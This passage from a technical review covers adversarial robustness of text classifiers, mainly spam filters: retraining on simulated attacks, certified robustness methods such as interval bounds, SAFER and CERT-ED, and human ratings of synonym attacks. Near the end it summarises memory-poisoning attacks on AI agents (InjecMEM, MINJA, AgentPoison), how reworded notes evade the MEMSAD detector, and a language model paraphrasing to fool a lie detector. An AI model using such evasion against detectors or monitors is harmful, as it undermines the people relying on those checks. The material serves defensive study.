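Li and Vorobeychik turned the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each spammer and each possible text, a variable is 1 if the spammer sends that text and 0 otherwise. The constraints ensure that each spammer chooses exactly one text and that no other text that passes the filter has a lower cost. The program takes the costs from a table, so they can be based on the plain distance, a class-based cost or any other measure.

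The full program would be far too large to solve, so the method takes two shortcuts:

1. Group the spam emails into 100 clusters, and let the average of each cluster stand for one spammer.
2. Start with a random list of possible attack texts, and find the best filter against spammers who can only use that list.
3. Search for each spammer's best reply to the new filter, and add any new texts to the list.
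4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list stops growing.

The averages are a rough approximation, since averaging several yes-or-no vectors usually produces fractions, which no real email's vector contains. In the experiments, 80 to 100 clusters still gave nearly the same error as using more, in much less time. The method beat the alternatives on all three 2014 data sets, including Ling-spam, where merging words had worked poorly.

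Its main weakness is that it can handle only a small number of features. In 2014 the authors thought the shortcuts made realistic problems solvable, but in 2016 Li and colleagues put the limit at 10 to 30 features, whereas a practical spam filter uses hundreds or thousands.

### Retraining on simulated attacks

The retraining method that Li and colleagues introduced in 2016, and Li and Vorobeychik developed further in 2018, avoids the large program:

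1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. Calculate each spammer's reply to it.
3. Add every new reply to the training data, labelled as spam, and keep all the earlier emails.
4. Train again, and repeat until no new replies appear.

This usually took 5 to 20 rounds. The method works with any learning algorithm and any model of the attacker, because the designer changes only the training data.

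The method comes with a guarantee. When it stops, the training data already include every spammer's reply to the final classifier. The training loss therefore includes the loss from those replies, along with losses from earlier replies, which can't be negative. If $L_A$ is the loss when spammers reply to the final classifier $w$, and $L_N$ is the loss on the enlarged training data, then

$$L_A(w) \le L_N(w)$$

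Training minimises the right-hand side, which limits the left. The guarantee covers only the spammers in the training data, and it requires finding their best replies exactly. The search used in practice changes one feature at a time and can miss the best reply. Repeating it from random starting points makes a miss less likely.

On Enron data with 30 features, retraining was nearly as good as the integer program and much faster. It also worked with 2,000 features for logistic regression, support vector machines and a neural network with three hidden layers. Spammers who cared less about staying close to their ideal text seriously damaged the ordinary classifiers but hardly affected the retrained ones. In a test on unaltered images of handwritten digits, the retrained classifiers were never significantly worse than the ordinary ones and sometimes better.

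Li and colleagues also retrained a classifier on the output of a model of human editing, which Ke and colleagues had built from their experiment. The retrained classifier caught more of the emails that participants had submitted. This test was fairly easy, because the model had learned from the same participants and the experiment used only ten original emails. The participants were much weaker attackers than the optimisation methods, so Li and colleagues suggested that automated attacks often overstate the risk. That was reasonable in 2016, but spammers can now use a language model to rewrite their emails.

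### When the defender assumes the wrong cost

Retraining protects against the replies that the designer's model of the spammer predicts. Suppose the designer of the original five-word filter assumes that spammers use the plain distance and will accept a distance of at most 1.5. Evasion requires a plain distance of 2, so the model predicts that the spammer will give up and send the ideal text. That text is already in the training data, so retraining stops after one round.

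If each swap actually costs the spammer 0.5, replacing "money" with "cash" and "offer" with "deal" costs only 1, and the email gets through. The designer's calculations were correct, but the guarantee applied only to a spammer with the costs the designer had assumed.

The opposite mistake is to assume that spammers can easily use swaps they wouldn't really use. Retraining then adds an email containing "cash", "cheap" and "deal" to the training data, labeled as spam. To catch it, the filter may have to give "cash" or "deal" a higher score, and will then flag more legitimate emails that contain them.

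In one experiment by Li and colleagues, retraining still worked well when the designer assumed that the attacker's cost rose exponentially with distance but it was quadratic. This error is mild because both costs increase with Euclidean distance and so rank possible edits in the same order. Mistaking a class-based cost for a Euclidean one is more serious because it reverses the order of a swap and a deletion. The paper's supplement plots a test with that mistake but doesn't discuss the result. In 2018, Li and Vorobeychik concluded more generally that retraining was considerably robust to several wrong models of the attacker.

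*How Robust is Robust ML?* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) raises similar doubts in a study of malicious PDF detectors. It notes that researchers usually design and test robust classifiers using simplified models of attacks on features. A real attacker has to produce a working file, just as a spammer has to produce a readable email.

### Certificates from interval bounds

A certificate is a proof that no permitted edit of a given text changes the classifier's label. It doesn't depend on how well a simulated attacker searches, but it still depends on the list of permitted edits. For film reviews, the substitution sets that Jia and colleagues used allowed a median of $10^{31}$ versions of each text, so testing them one by one was impossible. They calculated a range that must contain the classifier's output for all of them:

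1. For each word in the text, take the vectors of the word and all its permitted replacements. Record the lowest and highest value of each coordinate, which together define a box around the vectors.
2. Calculate the lowest and highest value that each unit in the next layer could have if its inputs were anywhere in those boxes.
3. Repeat this for every layer up to the output.
4. Issue a certificate if the whole output range corresponds to the correct label.

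The highest value of a weighted sum comes from taking the upper end of each input with a positive weight and the lower end of each input with a negative weight. In the original five-word filter, "money" can stay at 2 points or become "cash" at 0.5, "offer" can stay at 1 or become "deal" at 0, and "cheap" stays at 1.5, so the total is between 2 and 4.5. The filter flags only totals above 2, so it would not flag the lowest total, and the email gets no certificate, though it would get one with a threshold of 1.9.

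The range is exact for a linear filter but can be too wide for a neural network. Suppose two interchangeable words have the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the next unit adds the coordinates. The true result is 1 for both words, but the box around the two vectors also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the calculated range is 0 to 2. These errors accumulate from layer to layer, so a classifier may fail to get a certificate even if no attack on it would succeed.

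Jia and colleagues reduced the problem by training the network to keep its ranges narrow. They minimized a weighted average of the ordinary loss and the highest loss that the ranges allowed. The table shows results for a convolutional network on 1,000 film reviews.

| Training | Accuracy under a simulated attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random substitutions added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
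| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true accuracy against all permitted substitutions lies between the two columns. For the network trained with interval bounds, it is known to within one percentage point. This training reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%, a larger loss than synonym encoding caused. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the simulated attack took more than three hours.

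Wang and colleagues compared interval bounds with synonym encoding on convolutional networks. Under the worst of their three attacks, interval bounds gave accuracies of 71.5% on film reviews, 85.0% on news topics and 61.0% on Yahoo questions, 5 to 12 points higher than synonym encoding. On unaltered texts, synonym encoding was more accurate, by about 8 points for film reviews and much less for the other two data sets.

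*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the same approach to character substitutions as well as synonyms. Neither version suits large modern classifiers. When *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT, the bounds were too wide to certify anything, because their width grows exponentially with the number of layers.

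### Certificates from random substitution

SAFER, the method of Ye and colleagues, needs only the classifier's answers, so it works with BERT. It certifies a "smoothed" classifier, which takes a vote over many random versions of the text:

1. For each word $x$, list up to $K$ similar words. This list, $P_x$, is for the defender's random changes and is separate from the attacker's substitution set $S_x$.
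2. Replace every word in the text with a random member of its list, and record the classifier's label.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times, and give the text the most common label.
4. Check whether the winning margin is too large for any permitted substitution to overturn.

The last step works because similar words have similar lists. If an attacker replaces "money" with "cash", many of the random versions that the defender could have drawn before the swap are still possible after it. The smallest overlap between the lists of $x$ and any permitted replacement is

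$$q_x = \min_{x' \in S_x} \frac{|P_x \cap P_{x'}|}{|P_x|}$$

provided that the lists are the same length. If the attacker can replace $R$ words, the share of votes for any label can change by at most

$$q_X = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{R} q_{x_{i_j}}$$

where the product covers the $R$ words with the smallest overlaps. In the worst case, the leading label loses this share and the runner-up gains it. The text therefore gets a certificate if the lead is greater than $2q_X$, plus a small allowance for sampling error.

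Suppose an attacker can replace all ten words of an email, each with an overlap of 0.95, and the vote is 95% to 5%. The product is $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60, so $2q_X$ is about 0.80. With two labels and 5,000 samples, the allowance for sampling error is about 0.05. The lead of 0.90 is just above the sum of these two figures, about 0.85, so it is large enough.

Suppose the designer adds a looser synonym to one word's substitution set, and the synonym's overlap with that word is only 0.70. The product falls to about 0.44 and $2q_X$ rises to about 1.12, so the email loses its certificate. Since $q_x$ is a minimum over the substitution set, adding words can lower it but never raise it. Larger sets also weaken interval bounds, because another word can only widen the box.

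Losing the certificate doesn't mean an attack exists. Ye and colleagues proved, however, that no stronger bound can be derived from the classifier's vote shares alone.

If the words form separate classes and each word's list is its entire class, interchangeable words have identical lists. Every overlap is then 1 and $q_X$ is 0, so swaps do not change the vote shares. This happens in SAFER whenever a whole chain of linked synonyms has at most $K$ words. For those words, the method is a randomised version of the one-feature-per-class defence. The limit $K$ prevents a long chain from becoming one large class.

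The choice of $K$ involves the same trade-off as the size of a cluster. These results are for a convolutional network on film reviews:

| $K$ | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Longer lists overlap more, but they also make the random versions less like the original. With $K = 100$ and BERT, certified accuracy on film reviews reached 87.35%. Ordinary BERT scored 91% on unaltered reviews but only 20.1% under one attack. On Amazon reviews, which have five labels, SAFER's certified accuracy with a convolutional network was only 24.92%, though this was higher than the 14% from interval bounds.

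*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* later reported that SAFER's accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82% as it gained robustness. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of film reviews and beat every method it was compared with, but that is below the 87.35% from 2020. The two tests evidently differed, so the percentages are not comparable. Certified accuracy depends so strongly on the substitution sets that it is hard to interpret without them.

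### Certificates for edit distance

The certificates described so far cover only replacements from a list. They don't apply when a spammer deletes a word, adds one, or invents a new misspelling. Certificates for Levenshtein distance cover any insertions, deletions and substitutions, up to a fixed total.

*CERT-ED* (2024) also uses a vote over random versions of the text, but it creates them by deleting parts of the text at random. Suppose the defender deletes each word with probability $p_{del}$, and the attacker has replaced $r$ words. If the defender happens to delete all $r$ of those positions, the remaining text is the same as it would have been without the attack. This happens with probability $p_{del}^{\,r}$, so the share of votes for any label can change by at most

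$$1 - p_{del}^{\,r}$$

As with SAFER, the label is safe if the lead is more than twice this amount. The paper shows that replacements are the worst case, so a certificate for $r$ replacements also covers any mix of $r$ insertions, deletions and replacements.

The guarantee requires deleting most of the words. With a lead of 0.90 and no allowance for sampling error, deleting 90% of the words certifies up to 5 edits, while deleting half of them certifies none. The classifier must therefore recognise spam from about a tenth of the email. That may be possible for a long message, but "Winner, claim your money" would usually lose every word.

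This certificate covers many more kinds of edit than SAFER does, but allows far fewer edits per text. It also treats all replacements alike, so changing "money" to "cash" counts as much toward the limit as changing it to "meeting". An email with 20 good synonym swaps is well outside the guarantee, even though it may still read almost the same.

A faster approach is to limit how much the classifier's output can change with each edit. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, calculate this limit, called a Lipschitz constant, for convolutional classifiers and train them to keep it at 1. The gap between the top two class scores for a text then shows how many edits the classifier can withstand, without testing thousands of random versions of the text. The method is about 10,000 times faster than earlier ones.

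The guarantees are still weak. In news topic classification, Abad Rocamora and colleagues certified 38.80% of texts against one edit and 13.93% against two. If each edit changes a single letter, replacing "money" with "cash" takes five edits, which is more than these certificates cover. They also do not cover attacks like the one in which Llama 3.3 paraphrased whole statements to fool a lie detector, because a paraphrase can change most of the words.

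## Choosing between closeness to the original and tolerance of rewording

If an evasion cost is too high for a harmless rewording, the analyst overestimates the attacker's loss and may trust a filter that spammers can easily evade. If it is too low for a change that spoils the email, the analyst underestimates the loss and may guard against attacks that no spammer would send, usually by flagging more legitimate email. Changing $p$, the cost of a within-class swap, reduces one of these errors but increases the other.

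### One price for three substitutes

Suppose, with invented figures, that a spammer's ideal text, "Winner, claim your money", would make 100 sales per million emails, and that deleting "money" would lose 40 of them. Replacing "money" with "cash" would lose 4, with the misspelling "m0ney" 16, and with the poor synonym "currency" 36. On the scale of the adjustable cost, where a deletion counts as 1, the true losses from these replacements are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The table shows how far $p$ is above or below each true loss.

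| Replacement | True loss | $p=0$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=1$ | $p=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cash | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| m0ney | 0.4 | −0.4 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +1.6 |
| currency | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.4 | +0.1 | +1.1 |

Counting swaps as zero distance understates all three losses, and the plain distance ($p=2$) overstates them. The best single value of $p$ is 0.5, which still leaves an error of 0.4 for both "cash" and "currency".

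A better list helps more than a better $p$. If the analyst removes "currency" from the class, a $p$ of 0.25 is within 0.15 of both remaining losses. Using "currency" would then add 2 to the distance, which is much too high. Removing it therefore works only if spammers rarely need that word.

### What readers think of the substitutes

Researchers who design synonym attacks tend to report that the substitutes are good. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler, which uses counter-fitted vectors, and said that it preserves meaning and grammar. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced a genetic-algorithm attack and reported that people found the altered texts similar to the originals.

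Morris and colleagues asked people more directly how strongly they agreed that each attack's changes preserved the meaning. Ten people rated each of 100 successful examples for every combination of attack and data set, seeing both texts side by side with the differences highlighted. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree", TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. In one film review, "great character interaction" had become "gargantuan character interaction".

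The wording of the question may explain much of the disagreement with the earlier studies. Morris and colleagues note that people tend to call two texts similar when the texts share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. In their own study, only about five of the ten raters chose the most common answer on average, so the rating of any single text is rough.

The attacks also made the grammar worse. LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a" before a plural noun, which occurred 20 times in the original texts and 294 times in the altered ones.

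In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had people rate individual word swaps from four attacks. For each attack, ten people rated each of 100 word pairs shown alone, and five people rated each of another 100 shown in a short excerpt. They used a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant they "somewhat agree" that the swap preserves the meaning.

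| Attack | Source of substitutes | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | BERT's predictions | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

WordNet's substitutes lost the most when raters saw the context, probably because many were synonyms of the word in some other sense. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* examined 26,600 swaps that PWWS made in news articles and found that 20.2% fit the sense of the original word, while 75.4% belonged to a different sense. For example, WordNet offers "commend" for the sense of "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", and "urge" for a different sense. A program identified the senses, and WordNet often separates senses that are close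 in meaning, so readers might have accepted some of the 75.4%.

Hauser and colleagues also estimated how many complete attacks preserve the meaning. If readers accept a share $q$ of swaps, and the swaps are independent, the probability that they accept all $i$ swaps in a text is $q^i$. For TextFooler, $q$ is 24%, so this probability falls to about 6% for two swaps and 1.4% for three. Averaging over the number of swaps in each attack, Hauser and colleagues concluded that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve the meaning.

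They consider this estimate generous to the attacks, since readers probably become less tolerant as changes accumulate. But it could also be too strict, because it rejects a whole text for one poor word. And if good swaps tend to cluster in texts whose words have close synonyms, more attacks will consist entirely of good swaps than the formula predicts. Still, *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a separate evaluation that combined automatic measures with human judgements, also found that most attacks produced often unnatural language and did not properly preserve the original label.

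All these ratings are for substitutes that an attack selected, and those are probably worse than the average word on the attack's candidate list. An attack searches for words that mislead the classifier, and rare or odd words often do. In news topic classification, the words that TextFooler replaced appeared a median of 736 times in the training data, compared with 18 for the words it inserted.

A simulated attacker has the same bias when every word swap carries the same penalty. Given a choice between "cash" and "currency", it picks whichever the filter rates less suspicious, however badly it reads. The search therefore favours the swaps whose losses the analyst has most underestimated, so these errors don't average out.

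### What stricter limits change

Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's minimum cosine similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between whole texts, and added the grammar checker. On three sets of reviews, the average ratings rose to about 4, and the attack's success rate fell from 85–93% to 5–14%.

The limit on individual words mattered most. Without it, the success rate rose again to between 53% and 87%. Without the whole-text limit, the rate was between 23% and 45%, and without the grammar checker it barely changed. This suggests that, for a class-based cost, the choice of words in each class deserves more attention than any similarity score for the whole email.

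Strict similarity minimums more often exclude word swaps that readers would accept. Hauser and colleagues found that readers had accepted some swaps that fell below these minimums. A robustness test that applied them would exclude those swaps and make the classifier look safer than it is.

The improvement in grammar is also less certain than it looks. LanguageTool found no grammatical errors in the stricter attack's output, but the attack had used LanguageTool to choose its edits. LanguageTool also misses many errors. When *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* introduced an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct texts, LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors. The same paper found that similarity between counter-fitted vectors separates synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, but often ranks another form of the same word,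 such as "recommends" for "recommend", above a true synonym. Raising the minimum similarity can therefore remove true synonyms while keeping ungrammatical substitutes.

TextFooler also weakened its whole-text limit by comparing each new version with the previous version instead of the original, so small changes could add up to a large one, as in the chain from "cash" to "lost". When Hauser and colleagues compared every version with the original, at the same minimum similarity, the attack's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news topics and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews.

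### A text that works

One reply to these findings is that an attack can succeed even if the altered text is far from faultless. Morris and colleagues accept this for some attackers. Someone who downloads an illegally shared PDF knows that the uploader has altered it and doesn't care, provided the content is intact. Even ordinary readers miss many alterations. When people read a mix of original film reviews and ones altered by TextFooler, they judged 43% of the altered reviews to be real, compared with 81% of the originals.

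The reply is more convincing for spam than for film reviews. If an attack turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, a classifier that changes its label is correct, so the attack hasn't evaded it. An email that advertises "inexpensive credits" instead of "cheap loans" is still spam, even if raters think the rewording preserves the meaning poorly. The rewording may reduce sales, which the rating studies didn't measure.

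A reworded text must still keep certain parts of the original to work. When Sultana and colleagues had language models rewrite spam, the models often replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders, which a spammer would have to restore. Low ratings therefore show that counting substitutions as zero distance often understates the change in meaning, but they don't show how much it understates a spammer's loss.

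### Classifiers that ignore real changes

Too much tolerance can also damage a classifier, because training it to ignore synonym swaps may teach it to ignore swaps that reverse the meaning. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested this on the tasks of judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions are duplicates.

Each classifier was tested against two attacks. The synonym attack tries to change the classifier's answer while the correct answer stays the same. The antonym attack replaces one word to change the correct answer, and succeeds if the classifier's answer stays the same. For example, two questions asked about the difference between analog and digital systems. After the antonym attack changed "difference" to "sameness" in one of them, BERT still classified them as duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

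The table shows BERT's results on judging whether one sentence follows from another. SAFER's training method replaces words with random synonyms, while ordinary adversarial training adds simulated synonym attacks to the training data.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered text | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
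| Adversarial | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER gave the best protection against synonym attacks but made antonym attacks more successful. Accuracy on unaltered text hardly changed, so a designer who measured only that would miss this weakness.

Balanced training, which Chen and colleagues propose, creates a synonym version $x_s$ and an antonym version $x_a$ of each training text $x$. One form of it adds the penalty

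$$\max\big(0,\; m + d(x, x_s) - d(x, x_a)\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the classifier's internal representations of two texts. The penalty disappears once the antonym version is further from the original than the synonym version is, by a margin of at least $m$. This made antonym attacks much less successful, but gave up more than half of SAFER's improvement against synonym attacks.

The trade-off doesn't always appear. Adversarial training lowered the success of synonym attacks without making antonym attacks more successful on this task, and on duplicate questions it reduced BERT's antonym failures from 45% to 36%. When Chen and colleagues added or removed negations instead of using antonyms, they found a trade-off on duplicate questions but no significant one on this task. They also describe the synonym lists as neighbours in GloVe. If they used the ordinary GloVe vectors, which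 place antonyms close together, SAFER may have directly trained the classifier to ignore some antonyms.

Tolerating rewording is most dangerous for a spam filter when a small change separates a legitimate message from a malicious one. "Do not reply with your password" is a bank's warning, and "Do reply with your password" is phishing. A filter that treats them as equivalent must either block the warning or let the phishing through.

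### Why no distance limit fits every text

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain the general problem using images. They call a distance $d$ aligned with a task if

$$d(x, x_1) < d(x, x_2)$$

whenever $x$ and $x_1$ have the same correct label and $x_2$ has a different one. Suppose a distance breaks this rule, with $x_2$ at a distance of 2 from $x$ and $x_1$ at a distance of 3. A classifier that ignores only changes smaller than 2 may mislabel $x_1$. One that ignores all changes up to 3 will certainly mislabel $x_2$, because it must give it the same label as $x$.

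Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the second failure on handwritten digits. They studied a classifier with certificates for 87% of its test images, covering every change up to a certain size. They then altered images within that limit so that human judges saw a different digit. On the examples they made by hand, the classifier agreed with people only 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing among ten digits. A certificate for word substitutions can fail in the same way if the list of allowed substitutes includes a word that changes the correct label.

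They also proved that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. With such a distance, a designer could keep one labelled example of each class and give every new input the label of its nearest example, which would always be correct by the definition of alignment. A designer therefore can't avoid the difficulty of classification by perfecting the distance first.

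A useful model of the attacker's loss may still be possible despite the proof. An aligned distance would have to place every spam email closer to every other spam email than to any legitimate one. A spammer selling loans has no use for an advertisement for slimming pills, so a spammer's preferences needn't follow that pattern.

### Adding a literal check

A defender can combine a measure that tolerates synonyms with one that doesn't. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) studies AI agents that store notes and later retrieve the ones whose embeddings are closest to a user's question. An attacker may try to plant a harmful note. Before storing a note, the MEMSAD detector compares the note's embedding with those of recent questions and rejects the note if the embeddings are suspiciously similar.

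Synonym swaps can weaken this defence because they hardly move the embedding. If each swap moves it by at most $\epsilon$, $r$ swaps change its similarity to any question by at most $r\epsilon$. A reworded note is therefore almost as easy to retrieve as the original. But the same limit applies to the detector's score, so rewording can hide only notes that were barely above the threshold. Gowda's figures imply a maximum change of about 0.02.

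An extended detector also rejects notes in which short character sequences occur at unusual frequencies. The table gives the share of harmful notes each detector caught for each of three published attacks.

| Harmful notes | Embedding only | With character features |
|---|---|---|
| InjecMEM, original | 20% | 60% |
| InjecMEM, reworded | 0% | 40% |
| MINJA, original | 100% | 100% |
| MINJA, reworded | 80% | 80% |
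| AgentPoison, original or reworded | 100% | 100% |

The character features helped against InjecMEM but still missed more than half of its reworded notes, and they made no difference for the other two attacks. All the rates are multiples of 20%, which suggests they come from very few notes. Gowda also reports a test in which all of AgentPoison's reworded notes and 80% of MINJA's evaded the detector, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The results support using a literal check alongside a tolerant one, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

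### What the attacker actually loses

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* argues that, for data such as financial records, researchers should measure the attacker's costs instead of similarity. Suppose a fraudster changes a payment from \$200 to \$2,000 to get past a detector. Whether the two payments look similar is irrelevant if the larger one succeeds and makes a profit. The paper therefore doesn't require an altered input to preserve the original's meaning. It defines the attacker's utility as

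$$u(x') = g(x') - c(x, x')$$

where $g$ is the gain from a successful attack and $c$ is the cost of changing $x$ into $x'$. The attacker goes ahead if the utility is at least some minimum $\tau$. If the gain is the same for every version, the cost budget is $g - \tau$. A fraudster who would gain \$50 and wants a profit of at least \$10 can spend up to \$40 on changes.

This argument needs some adjustment for email, because typing "cash" instead of "money" costs a spammer almost nothing. The loss comes from the gain, which falls if fewer people respond to the new wording. Let $\rho(x)$ be the response rate for text $x$ among people who receive it. If every response has the same value, the cost of a swap relative to a deletion is

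$$p = \frac{\rho(x^A) - \rho(x_{swap})}{\rho(x^A) - \rho(x_{del})}$$

In the opening example, swapping in "cash" loses 4 sales and deleting the word loses 40, so $p = 4/40 = 0.1$. The number of emails and the profit per sale cancel out, so the analyst needs only the three response rates. If a swap improved the response rate, $p$ would be negative, but that would mean the original wasn't the spammer's ideal text.

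Those response rates are the missing evidence. In the published 2014 NeurIPS reviews, the reviewer who expected heavily reworded spam to stop working also asked whether anyone could identify the point at which no attacker would bother to send it. Li and Vorobeychik agreed that such a point must exist, but said that measuring how the response rate depends on an email's content was still an open question. They suggested that research on the economics of spam might help.

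Measuring small losses in sales directly would take an enormous experiment. If the original email makes 100 sales per million copies and an altered version makes 96, a researcher would have to send about 49 million copies of each for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. The researcher could instead send random versions of a legitimate advertisement and count clicks, which are more common than sales. But clicks are an imperfect substitute, because a misspelling might put people off only when they have to pay.

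The effect of many swaps may not be the sum of their separate effects. If each good swap keeps 96% of the remaining sales, ten swaps leave about 66 of the original 100, and 40 leave about 20. Subtracting 4 sales for every swap would give a loss of 160 after 40 swaps, which is more than the original 100. If readers overlook a few odd words and then suddenly lose trust, a constant $p$ overstates the loss from the first few swaps and understates it around the point where trust collapses. A single $p$ is therefore most reliable for small numbers of swaps.

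### Choosing a value for $p$

Defenders need only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, as *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* points out, because a system that resists attackers with those costs also resists attackers with higher ones. For word classes, this means choosing $p$ near the bottom of its plausible range. It should normally be above 0, so that small losses can add up, and high enough that the extra false alarms don't outweigh the protection.

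Sometimes a rough estimate of $p$ is enough. In the five-word filter with both word classes, the minimal evasion cost is $2p$ for any $p$ up to 1, because the attacker does best by swapping two words. An attacker with a budget of 1.2 can therefore evade the filter when $p$ is at most 0.6. An analyst who believes that $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.4 doesn't need an exact value to conclude that this attacker will evade the filter. If the plausible range includes 0.6, the analyst should report both outcomes.

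Synonyms and misspellings probably need different values of $p$. An analyst can't estimate these values from the 2016 experiment, because its participants lost no sales by misspelling words. Reader ratings don't provide them either, because a drop from 5 to 4 on a rating scale doesn't correspond to any known number of lost sales. Ratings can still help the analyst decide which words belong in a class, especially if raters see each word in context.

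### Measures for losses, limits and scores

The adjustable class-based cost, with a positive $p$ and separate values for different kinds of swap, is a reasonable model of the attacker's loss. Overlapping substitution sets usually work better here than strict classes. If the spammer can use any message that sells the product, the analyst should estimate the response to each message directly instead of measuring its distance from one ideal text.

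A robustness test needs a clear limit on changes to the text more than an exact measure of their size. The designer can use a list of substitutes that readers have approved in context, cap the number of swaps, and compare every version with the original text. Separate limits on deletions, additions and new misspellings would cover attacks that the list leaves out. The test should also include small changes that reverse the correct label, to check that the classifier still responds to them.

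The best way to score a finished rewrite is to highlight the changes and ask a reader directly whether they preserve the meaning. When there are too many texts for people to read, checking that the original and the rewrite imply each other is safer than using a similarity score that may treat antonyms as synonyms. For spam, the evaluator should also report the number of edits separately and check that the offer and contact details survive, because an email that keeps almost all of its meaning can still be useless to the spammer if the link is missing.
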